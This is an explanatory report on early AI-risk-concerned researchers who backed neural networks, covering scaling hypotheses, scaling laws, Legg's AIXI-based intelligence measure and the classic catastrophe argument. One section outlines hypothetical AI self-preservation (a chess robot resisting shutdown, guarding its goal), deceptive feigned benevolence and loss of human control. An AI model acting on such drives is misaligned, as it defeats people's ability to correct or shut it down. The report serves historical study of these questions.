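# Early researchers who feared AI catastrophe and backed neural networks, and how their peers received them

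## Neural networks, scaling and AI risk: the background

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's leading AI systems, learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The argument that advanced AI might end in catastrophe is older than the success of these networks, and its best-known early proponents expected little from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that did much to develop the argument, wrote in a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would take new insight, not faster hardware, to solve.

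Yet some founders of the companies that later built the largest networks shared the fear. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. He told TIME that he would raise the risks of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. Dario Amodei led the growth of its language models before co-founding a rival, Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, urged researchers to prepare for "prosaic AGI", his name for AGI built with existing methods. In this report, "risk-concerned backers" means these four and a few forum writers, who both feared catastrophe from advanced AI and backed neural networks as a way to build it before OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. Some of them expected that making the networks larger would be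 enough to build it.

### What a neural network is, and what "larger" means

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers. The earliest well-known version, Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, multiplied each input number by a weight, added up the results and answered yes or no according to the sign of the sum. After a wrong answer, the training procedure adjusted the weights slightly to move the sum toward the right answer. This works only where a flat boundary separates the yes cases from the no cases. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that a Perceptron therefore cannot learn "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. According to Yudkowsky, writing on Overcoming Bias, that finding halted research on neural networks for ten years.

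The way out was to put further layers of units between input and output, and to have each unit pass its sum through a curved function. (Without the curve, any stack of layers does the work of a single layer.) That left the problem of deciding which of the many weights to change after an error. Backpropagation, the standard answer, starts at the output and works backwards. For each weight *w* it computes the slope ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error *E* changes as *w* rises, and then applies

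new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂E/∂w

where η is a small step size. With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the weight drops by 0.02. Training repeats this over a great many examples until the error stops falling. Deep learning is the same procedure in networks of many layers. Nobody writes the finished network's abilities into it, and nobody can read them off from the weights at a glance, which bears on why some theorists distrusted the method.

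OpenAI's GPT models learn by predicting the next word of text from the internet. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) describes how such a model picks up regularities that each make the next word a little easier to guess. The model first learns letter frequencies and spelling, then which words tend to appear together, and much later facts such as that ice cream in a freezer will freeze and not melt.

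People who call a model larger may mean that it has more parameters, was trained on more data, or used more compute in training. Parameters are the network's adjustable weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Compute is the amount of calculation spent on training. It grows with both parameters and data, because a bigger network does more arithmetic on every word and more data means more words. Branwen gives GPT-3's compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10^23 operations. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations per second.

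In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as these quantities grow. For compute, the version of the curve that Branwen uses is

*L* = 2.57 × *C*^−0.048

where *L* is the error and *C* the compute in petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.048, or about 0.9. So each tenfold increase cuts the error by roughly a tenth, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by a little over a quarter. The curve is silent on what abilities a given cut will bring, and Branwen knew of no one who had predicted GPT-3's in advance. Backers of networks were themselves divided over how far size alone would go: on the strong scaling hypothesis it would be enough once a suitable architecture existed, while on the weak one researchers still had to invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

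### Expected utility

The classic argument that AI is dangerous uses mathematics from economics. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability.

Yudkowsky's MIRI talk *AI Alignment* gives the example of a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. For someone whose utility is proportional to dollars, the gamble is better, because it is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, compared with 1 for the certain million. Most people take the certain million, and they need not be making a mistake. If having $1 million is worth 10 to a person, $5 million is worth only 11, and nothing is worth 0, then the certain option has an expected utility of 10 and the gamble has 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. Both choosers maximize expected utility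 and differ only in how much they value each outcome.

At a conference in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the usual explanation of why a machine would choose this way. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. More generally, under the expected utility theorem, an agent whose choices do not fit some utility function and some set of probabilities is open to losses that bring it nothing in return. Omohundro inferred that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such weaknesses and so behave more and more like a maximizer.

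The Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2012) noticed a gap in the inference in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping some of them, and it saves the effort of removing them. The theorem describes an ideal that a system might approach, but it does not establish that any particular system will. Even so, early writers made a habit of using the utility-maximizer frame, which analyses advanced AI as an agent that picks actions to maximize the expected value of a fixed goal.

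### The classic argument for catastrophe

The argument has four steps and starts with a capable agent. Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether its builders used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The system doesn't have to be conscious. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell located the danger simply in the ability to make high-quality decisions, in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. This step doesn't rule out neural networks, so a person could back them and accept the argument as it stood.

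The second step gives the agent a fixed goal that omits something people value. Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) gives the clearest explanation of why an omission can do so much harm. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can influence, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program that runs a factory and counts only output would, without any malice, pollute a river to any extent if that produced one more unit.

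Some actions help an agent achieve almost any goal. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot would score actions that keep it running higher than actions that let people unplug it, because it can't win games while switched off. More computers, energy and matter would also help it, as would protecting its goal from change, since a future version with a different goal would stop playing chess. Even an agent with a modest goal could still be unsafe. Bostrom observed that an agent tasked with making exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check and recheck its count, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it cared about.

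The last step is loss of control. People will want to correct the system once they see what its goal left out, but by then the system will have reason to stop them. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that an unsafe AI might act benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. They also thought this could happen quickly, because an AI able to do AI research could improve itself faster than people could devise safeguards.

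Bostrom's claim about goals concerns what is possible and gives little indication of which goals engineers will produce. He confined the case for unlimited resource-gathering mainly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals and the technology to expand easily. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) described tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he allowed that designers might counteract them. The argument shows that a harmless-sounding goal does not guarantee harmless behaviour, but it does not give a probability of disaster. It also assumes a stable goal, and no line of code in a trained network specifies one.

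### Machine-learning researchers and AI-risk theorists

The risk-concerned backers had two sets of peers. One was machine-learning researchers in universities and company laboratories, who built systems that learn from data and judged them mostly by measured performance on set tasks. Many doubted that networks would go far. Sutskever, quoted by Branwen, recalled that people in the field did not believe anyone could train large networks, and that they lacked conviction as well as data and compute. Even researchers who had confidence in networks did not necessarily have confidence in AGI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, both thought Legg "pretty crazy" for forecasting human-level AI by 2028, Legg told TIME. Even inside DeepMind, few people believed that scale would soon lead to AGI. *What just happened?*, a critical retrospective by a former OpenAI researcher,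 describes almost nobody except Legg as sympathetic to that belief in 2019, though this is one person's impression, written years later.

The AI-risk theorists gathered around an institute and a website. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI, then came to fear the result. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and, according to its later funder Open Philanthropy, turned from publicizing the problem to highly theoretical research. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky launched in 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias. MIRI asked which parts of the problem would stay unsolved "even if the challenge was far simpler", in the words of its own summary, and built mathematical models of those parts. This theory-first approach to safety seeks to understand ideal agents before turning to any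 particular kind of system.

MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* favours designs that people can inspect and understand over impressive ones that they cannot. This preference is a stronger reason to avoid neural networks than anything in Yudkowsky's 2008 post, which mainly criticised marketing. In that post he called backpropagation clever and useful, judged a neural network easier to analyse than the logic programs of the time, and expected those programs never to produce general intelligence. The theorists did not rule out neural networks either. Yudkowsky and colleagues listed enormous datasets, and hardware fast enough for algorithms that need a lot of computation, among the reasons AI might come sooner than people thought.

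### Chronology, 2008 to May 2020

- **February 2008:** Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives* in the proceedings of the first conference on AGI.
- **November 2008:** Yudkowsky posted "Logical or Connectionist AI?", his criticism of the enthusiasm for neural networks.
- **2010:** Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind.
- **2011:** In an interview on LessWrong, Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%.
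- **2012:** Bostrom published *The Superintelligent Will* in May. In the autumn Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, with a deep neural network, and much of the field changed course.
- **2013:** The Singularity Institute took the name MIRI.
- **2015:** In January a conference brought AI leaders from universities and industry together with MIRI and related organizations. In December Sutskever and others founded OpenAI.
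- **2016:** Amodei was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early example of ML-grounded safety work, which states safety problems in terms of machine-learning systems and tests ideas on such systems where it can.
- **Around 2018:** Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, according to *What just happened?*.
- **2019:** OpenAI announced GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters.
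- **2020:** Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling curves in January, and OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May.

Some early researchers backed neural networks and worried about AI risk, but that alone does not show that concern about AI risk never depended on the utility-maximizer frame. A person can back neural networks and still reason about danger in terms of maximizers, and Legg studied under Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent. Whether the concern depended on that frame turns on what arguments these researchers gave, and on whether those arguments still hold without assuming that the AI is a maximizer.

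The other question is whether they had little say over the safety agenda before 2020. Several held senior posts at the laboratories, and a widely read paper listed Amodei as its first author, so they were not obviously obscure. But a senior post did not necessarily bring influence over which safety problems other people worked on or who funded that work.

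## Betting on neural networks and betting on scale

Before 2020, a researcher could back neural networks without betting on scale. The most modest position was that networks were promising and more worth pursuing than hand-written rules. Someone who held it could still think that AGI would require new ideas or would never arrive.

Both scaling hypotheses hold that AGI will take very large networks and a great deal of compute. The weak hypothesis holds that it will also take a series of algorithms still to be invented. The strong hypothesis has a single precondition, which Gwern Branwen stated in *The Scaling Hypothesis*: someone first has to find an architecture that scales and that, like the brain, works in much the same way on every kind of input. Engineers then only have to train larger and larger networks on enough data. On this view, sophisticated behaviour appears because it is the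 easiest way for a network to do well on so many tasks at once.

Suppose a laboratory received a thousand times its present compute and all the data it could use, but could invent no new algorithms. If the strong hypothesis is true, it would end up with AGI or something close, whereas if the weak one is true, it would get a bigger version of its existing systems, still missing the same abilities. Compute is valuable either way, so we can't tell from a large computing budget which hypothesis a laboratory believes.

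### DeepMind's bet and OpenAI's

Branwen used the two hypotheses to explain why OpenAI built GPT-3 and DeepMind, which had far more money and staff, did not. In his view, DeepMind expected to reproduce a mammal's brain module by module. Each module would be large and expensive, but someone would still have to invent and tune it, and compute was mainly "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms". On this account, animal brains differ mostly in degree, so an AI with the general intelligence of a rat would be most of the way to a human one. This would explain the company's interest in neuroscience and programs such as Agent57, an Atari player that combined many separate techniques. DeepMind did not stake the company on scale, though it spent heavily on it once a design clearly benefited, as with the game-playing program AlphaZero.

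OpenAI bet that simple learning algorithms, run on large and uniform networks, would produce abilities nobody had designed, and that those abilities would bring in money for more compute. Branwen gave this as the reason OpenAI, until then a pure nonprofit, set up a for-profit arm that could take investment. OpenAI had little to lose, because it was never going to beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach.

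Branwen was an outsider to both companies, and they were less clearly divided than he suggested. He attributed the weak hypothesis to Demis Hassabis in particular and was unsure about Legg. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls that Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI was about six years away, for reasons much like Amodei's. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the transcript of an early 2025 event, Amodei recalled that OpenAI's leaders generally accepted the scaling hypothesis but many people inside the company did not.

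### The Big Blob of Compute and The Bitter Lesson

Amodei had written down a version of the strong hypothesis before Branwen did, in his unreleased document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The fullest description is the one he gave in early 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Clever new techniques matter very little, he said, and only a few things matter much. He thought he had listed seven:

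1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep driving improvement however large the model becomes
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a network stable while it trains

Amodei meant the document's list to cover language models as well as OpenAI's other work in those years, which included training robots and a system that played the video game Dota. The kinds of objective he had in mind included predicting the next word and reaching a goal, such as winning a game.

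A believer in the weak hypothesis would object to the fifth item. Any text supplies a score for next-word prediction, but many valuable tasks have no ready-made score, and working out how to score them might require the sort of invention that is unnecessary under the strong hypothesis. Amodei partly concedes this. He told Patel that his one remaining doubt over long timescales concerns tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. But he is nearly certain that skill at checkable tasks will carry over to them, because he already sees it happening.

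The document's date is uncertain. Amodei said he held the hypothesis in 2017, but also that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. In the same interview he placed the work on GPT-1 in 2017, so he may be dating both a year too early. Ngo also estimates around 2018, so mid-2018 is the best guess.

The idea was older. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, a 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei dated it to between 2014 and 2017. His first job in AI was at the Chinese company Baidu, where his group had to build the best speech recognizer it could and had plenty of data and processors. He tried adding layers, training for longer and using more data, and the results kept improving in the same regular way. At first he assumed this was peculiar to speech. Shortly before OpenAI started, he met Sutskever, who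 told him, "The models, they just want to learn", and he began to think the pattern was general. He later saw it in Dota and in robotics. Colleagues thought robotics was a counterexample because it had so little data, but he found the same trend in the data that existed.

These recollections come from a man whose company depends on the hypothesis being true, and outsiders cannot compare them with the text. But they include his doubts as well as flattering details. He put the chance that scaling would work at about 50% in 2019, and in 2020 he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, would be more efficient than continuing to enlarge language models.

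Amodei calls his hypothesis "basically the same" as that of *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published in March 2019. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech and vision. General methods that exploited growing computing power had repeatedly overtaken programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. He singled out two such methods, search and learning.

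Sutton's lesson resembles Amodei's hypothesis but is weaker. Researchers can learn from it which kind of method to look for, but not whether they have found it. Sutton is unconvinced by large language models. Patel, who had interviewed him, put a version of the objection to Amodei, suggesting that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei granted that there is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, far more than any human sees. He answered that a network starts from random weights, whereas a brain starts with what evolution put there, so training a model is partly like evolution and partly like a person's learning. He guessed that the puzzle would not matter in practice.

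Amodei did publish a measurement of the first item on his list. *AI and Compute*, which he and Danny Hernandez wrote for OpenAI in May 2018, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. That pace did not last. GPT-3, the largest network anyone had trained by May 2020, took only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program. At the earlier rate, it would have taken several hundred times as much as AlphaGo Zero. The post also did not measure how much the added compute improved the systems.

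### What the scaling law predicts

The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020 related the computing power used to train a language model to the model's skill at predicting text. The law bears on intelligence only if predicting text very well requires intelligence.

Branwen argued that it does, because once a model has mastered spelling and grammar, it can lower its error only by getting subtler things right, such as which pronoun to use or whether a character has died. Picking "he" or "she" at random adds less than 0.02 bits per character to the error, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and forgetting that a character has died adds far less. Memorizing helps only up to a point. A network could store tens of thousands of sums, but the store has to grow with every new sum, while a procedure for addition stays the same size. With enough varied examples,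 predicting with the procedure therefore takes less storage than memorizing the sums.

This shows what a model with a low enough error would have to know, and gives no assurance that anyone could afford to train one. That was why the argument had never convinced Branwen. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is also a complete recipe for intelligence on paper, and no computer could run it. Training might need more text than exists, or the networks might stop improving at some size. The law was evidence on exactly this point. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, it gives an error of

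*L* = 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 ≈ 2.57 × 0.675 ≈ 1.73

and for a model with a thousand times the compute,

*L* = 2.57 × 3,640,000^−0.048 ≈ 2.57 × 0.484 ≈ 1.24

Branwen compared the 1.73 with a figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved the error. But GPT-2's figure is in bits, while the formula behind the 1.73 uses natural logarithms. After conversion, GPT-2's figure is about 2.3, so the error fell by about a quarter. If anything, this strengthens his point, because a drop of a quarter had come with the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 mostly lacked. By the same formula, another thousandfold increase in compute would cut the error by a similar proportion.

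The formula does not predict which skills a further drop in error would bring. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that a model's average error is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while the arrival of a particular skill is as hard to predict as the weather on a particular day. Some skills do improve gradually before the improvement shows in a model's answers. The probability that a model gives the right answer to a sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it ever answers correctly.

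The law also describes only the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still uses prediction error to forecast how capable a model will be after that stage, but he notes that this error doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal prediction errors but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning. This fits Amodei's list, which allowed for more than one objective, better than the idea that a large enough text predictor would suffice.

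In 2022, DeepMind researchers corrected the scaling law in a paper usually called Chinchilla, after the model it introduced. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a laboratory with ten times more compute make its model 5.5 times larger and its training text only 1.8 times longer. The Chinchilla team found that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. GPT-3 and the models that imitated it had therefore been too large for the amount of text used to train them. Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, predicted that parameter counts would stop rising as a result. The new formula also included a minimum error, since some of what people write is unpredictable to any model, whereas the 2020 curve heads towards zero. Error still fell smoothly with compute, so the correction did not undermine the bet on scale.

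Long extrapolations were less accurate. In 2020 Branwen guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error a human would, and calculated that matching a human would take 2.2 million times its compute. He called this extrapolation irresponsible. By late 2026, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish had said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10^26 operations to train (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's training compute. A commenter replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the strongest models may have used more.

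The formula holds the method fixed, so it leaves out better methods, which made up much of the difference. Amodei told the CFR audience that the cost of reaching a given level of intelligence was falling about fourfold a year. Over five years that compounds to a factor of about a thousand, as much as the whole increase in compute described above. Progress can also change pace abruptly. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

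This only partly supports the weak hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, researchers would have to invent algorithms for abilities that larger networks lacked, whereas many of the improvements since 2020 have produced the same abilities with less compute. Nobody would have needed these improvements with unlimited compute. But no laboratory has unlimited compute, and anyone who took the strong hypothesis to mean that hardware alone would determine the rate of progress was wrong.

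### Who held which view before GPT-3

The seven people most often named as early believers held different views. The table applies three tests to what each thought before May 2020. "Weak" means the evidence is thin or indirect, and "fails" means the person does not meet the test.

| Person | Feared catastrophe | Backed networks | Expected scale to suffice | Earliest written evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
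| Shane Legg | Yes | Yes | Weak: a secondhand recollection of 2019 | Forecasts from 2009; LessWrong interview, 2011 |
| Demis Hassabis | Weak: signed a 2015 letter on safety research | Yes | Fails: expected to need new algorithms | The 2015 letter; a review of neuroscience and AI, 2017 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Weak: one private email | Yes | Yes | ImageNet paper, 2012 (networks); email, 2016 (danger) |
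| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | Partly: about 50% likely in 2019 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016; unpublished document, about 2018 |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Yes, as a possibility to prepare for | Fails: argued only that it might | Essay on prosaic AGI, 2016 |
| Jacob Cannell | Weak | Yes | Largely | LessWrong essay, 2015 |
| Hans Moravec | Fails: welcomed machine successors | Weak | Largely: saw hardware as the bottleneck | *Mind Children*, 1988 |

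Amodei comes closest to passing all three, but he was only at even odds a year before GPT-3. Sutskever's faith in scale is better documented than his fear. Branwen quotes him as saying in the summer of 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things". The evidence of his fear is a January 2016 email to Elon Musk, which OpenAI released in 2024. In it, Sutskever considered what would happen if someone unscrupulous built an unsafe AI that then improved very fast, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI.

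Legg's case is the reverse, since he voiced his fears early and publicly but the evidence about his views on scale is only indirect. Branwen counts him among a few "diehard connectionists", meaning stubborn believers in neural networks, and Ngo remembers him as sympathetic to Leike's forecast. His 2028 date for human-level AI relied on the growth of computing power, which is consistent with either scaling hypothesis.

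Cannell, a LessWrong writer, argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that the brain is mostly one general learning system rather than a collection of specialized organs. If so, a neural network with comparable computing power might match it. Branwen cites the essay when he states the strong scaling hypothesis. Cannell expected brain-like machines to have fairly humanlike minds, so he had less reason than Yudkowsky to expect disaster.

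Moravec, a roboticist, made the earliest and boldest forecast. In 1998 he wrote that AI had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years because researchers could not afford fast enough machines. He expected a computer costing about $1,000 to match an animal between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s, and a human in the 2020s. The network that won ImageNet in 2012 ran on two gaming cards with a list price of $500 each. However, Moravec's argument was more about hardware than neural networks, and he saw no danger in the progress he predicted. He looked forward to robots taking over from humanity as its descendants.

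### Amodei, Sutskever and Hassabis in 2025 and 2026

Amodei has grown more confident. In early 2025 he was 70 or 80% sure that within about two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any job that a person can do remotely. A year later he told Patel that he still held the hypothesis of his old document, and put the chance of such systems within ten years at 90%. He now sees reinforcement learning improving with scale as text prediction did. In a January 2026 essay reported by Fortune (2026), he thought such systems might arrive in one or two years. Ngo notes that Amodei and Leike had both expected AGI by now, though they were closer than almost anyone who thought progress would be slow. Amodei is still afraid of the risks, and has since called for coordination to pace the development of the most advanced systems, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for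 understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Sutskever has moved the other way, to a view close to the weak hypothesis. He left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to a new age of research. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, because models still generalize much worse than people do.

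Hassabis's views have stayed close to Branwen's description of them. In December 2025 he said that laboratories must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and could conceivably be all of it. He still expected that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs. At Davos the following month, on a panel with Amodei, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade.

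## Shane Legg, universal intelligence and DeepMind's founding view of risk

In about 1999, while working as a software engineer, Shane Legg read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that a machine would probably match human intelligence by about 2028. According to TIME, he took this seriously enough to return to university. In 2003 he began his doctorate under Hutter in Lugano, Switzerland, and spent most of it on the mathematics of a perfect agent, which had little to do with neural networks.

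### AIXI

Hutter devised this agent, AIXI, in the late 1990s by combining a prediction method with a rule for choosing actions. The prediction method, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, starts with every environment that a computer program could describe. It discards those that contradict what the agent has seen so far and, among the rest, gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

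For each possible action, AIXI then calculates the reward it could expect in each remaining environment if it kept choosing as well as possible. It takes the action with the highest weighted average reward and repeats the calculation after every new observation.

The preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. Legg and Hutter illustrated it with an intelligence test question about which number comes after 2, 4, 6 and 8. Adding 2 each time gives 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but it gives 58 next. Both rules fit the four numbers, and people answer 10 because adding 2 is simpler.

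Hutter proved that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so. But no computer can run it, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every environment and there are far too many possible futures to consider. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) wrote that the practical methods derived from such theories had all been "a mere shadow of their original founding theory".

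### The universal intelligence measure

If AIXI is the best possible agent, the same mathematics can rank all the others. Legg and Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), starting from an informal definition of intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

with these symbols:

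- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, which takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
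- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to μ, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent player will notice and change the guess.

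Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 0.25 and 0.03125. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the more complex one. Agent B scores 0.6 and 1.0.

Υ(A) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2 ≈ 0.231

Υ(B) = 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.03125 × 1.0 ≈ 0.181

B has the higher unweighted average, 0.8 against 0.55, and a perfect score in the complex environment. A still scores higher overall because the simple environment counts eight times as much. The weights depend on how long an environment takes to describe, not on how hard it is to do well there. An extremely complicated environment could still give full reward whatever the agent did.

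Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would penalize narrow skill. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and the machine could do nothing else. A program that kept a table of which actions had led to reward after which observations would rank above Deep Blue. AIXI has the highest possible score, but since K is not computable, nobody can calculate an exact score for a real system.

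Critics have objected to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

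Hutter himself co-wrote the most damaging objection. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the ranking depends on the choice of reference computer, and called the measure "entirely subjective". In the toy case, a different computer might need 5 bits to describe the first environment and 2 to describe the second, and B would then win by 0.269 to 0.078. Legg and Hutter had noted that changing computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and that this number is small for reasonable computers. But a difference of only three bits changes a weight by a factor of eight. Leike and Hutter also described reference computers that would make AIXI itself behave very badly.

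So the measure isn't a neutral scale for rating a neural network or a person. Legg and Veness (2011) still tried to turn it into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, because they thought AGI researchers would otherwise have no reliable way to measure progress. Legg was at DeepMind by then.

### The dangers in Legg's thesis

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, rises with its ability to collect reward, whatever the reward is for. In the last chapter of his thesis, Legg concluded from this that a superintelligent machine would "by definition" be able to achieve a vast range of goals, and so would come close to absolute power. He wrote that power amplifies intention and is neither good nor evil in itself.

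Legg argued that the human brain is very unlikely to be the upper limit of intelligence. Signals travel along a nerve fibre at up to 75 metres per second, and about four million times faster along the wires of a chip. A human brain weighs 1.4 kg and runs on about 25 watts, while an artificial one could fill a building. Legg thought the first convincing demonstration of general intelligence in a machine would soon prompt somebody to build a much larger one. He then cited the mathematician I. J. Good, who had predicted in 1965 that such machines would design better machines in an "intelligence explosion".

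Legg concluded in the chapter that even a small chance of intelligent machines in the foreseeable future justifies starting to think about them early. Society has often worked out the ethics of a technology only after it arrived, and took centuries to debate principles that now seem obvious, such as racial equality. If people wait until intelligent machines look imminent, he argued, they will have no time left to think properly.

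Legg gave no probability of disaster and did not explain how a machine would come to have harmful aims, the question on which Omohundro and Bostrom spent most of their effort. His argument requires only that the machine be very capable and that nobody can count on its intentions. But the machine in his thesis was a pure reward maximizer, so it is hard to use him as evidence for or against the view that fear of AI catastrophe depended on thinking of AI as a maximizer.

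He was close to the theorists. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organization working on safe AI, though he added that none of Yudkowsky's writings had appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The institute listed a paper by Hutter among its core readings, and Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with it, was studying whether AIXI could help analyse the safety of intelligent machines.

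### From AIXI to neural networks

Legg's results gave him a reason to look beyond AIXI. He had shown that an algorithm able to predict every sequence up to even a moderate complexity would have to be very complex itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove, would also hinder any attempt to find such an algorithm by proof. A workable AI would have to be limited to predicting the kinds of sequence that a computer can generate with limited time and memory, and his thesis left open how to do that.

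Legg's thesis pointed to the brain as proof that general intelligence was possible. The neocortex, which handles vision, language and planning, has much the same six-layer structure throughout. In one experiment, researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the hearing area and signals from the ears went to the visual area, and each area learned to process what it received. This suggested that the neocortex uses a single learning method that adapts to whatever data it gets. Legg estimated the brain's capacity at about 10^16 operations per second, based on 10^14 connections each working up to 100 times a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 reached 10^15.

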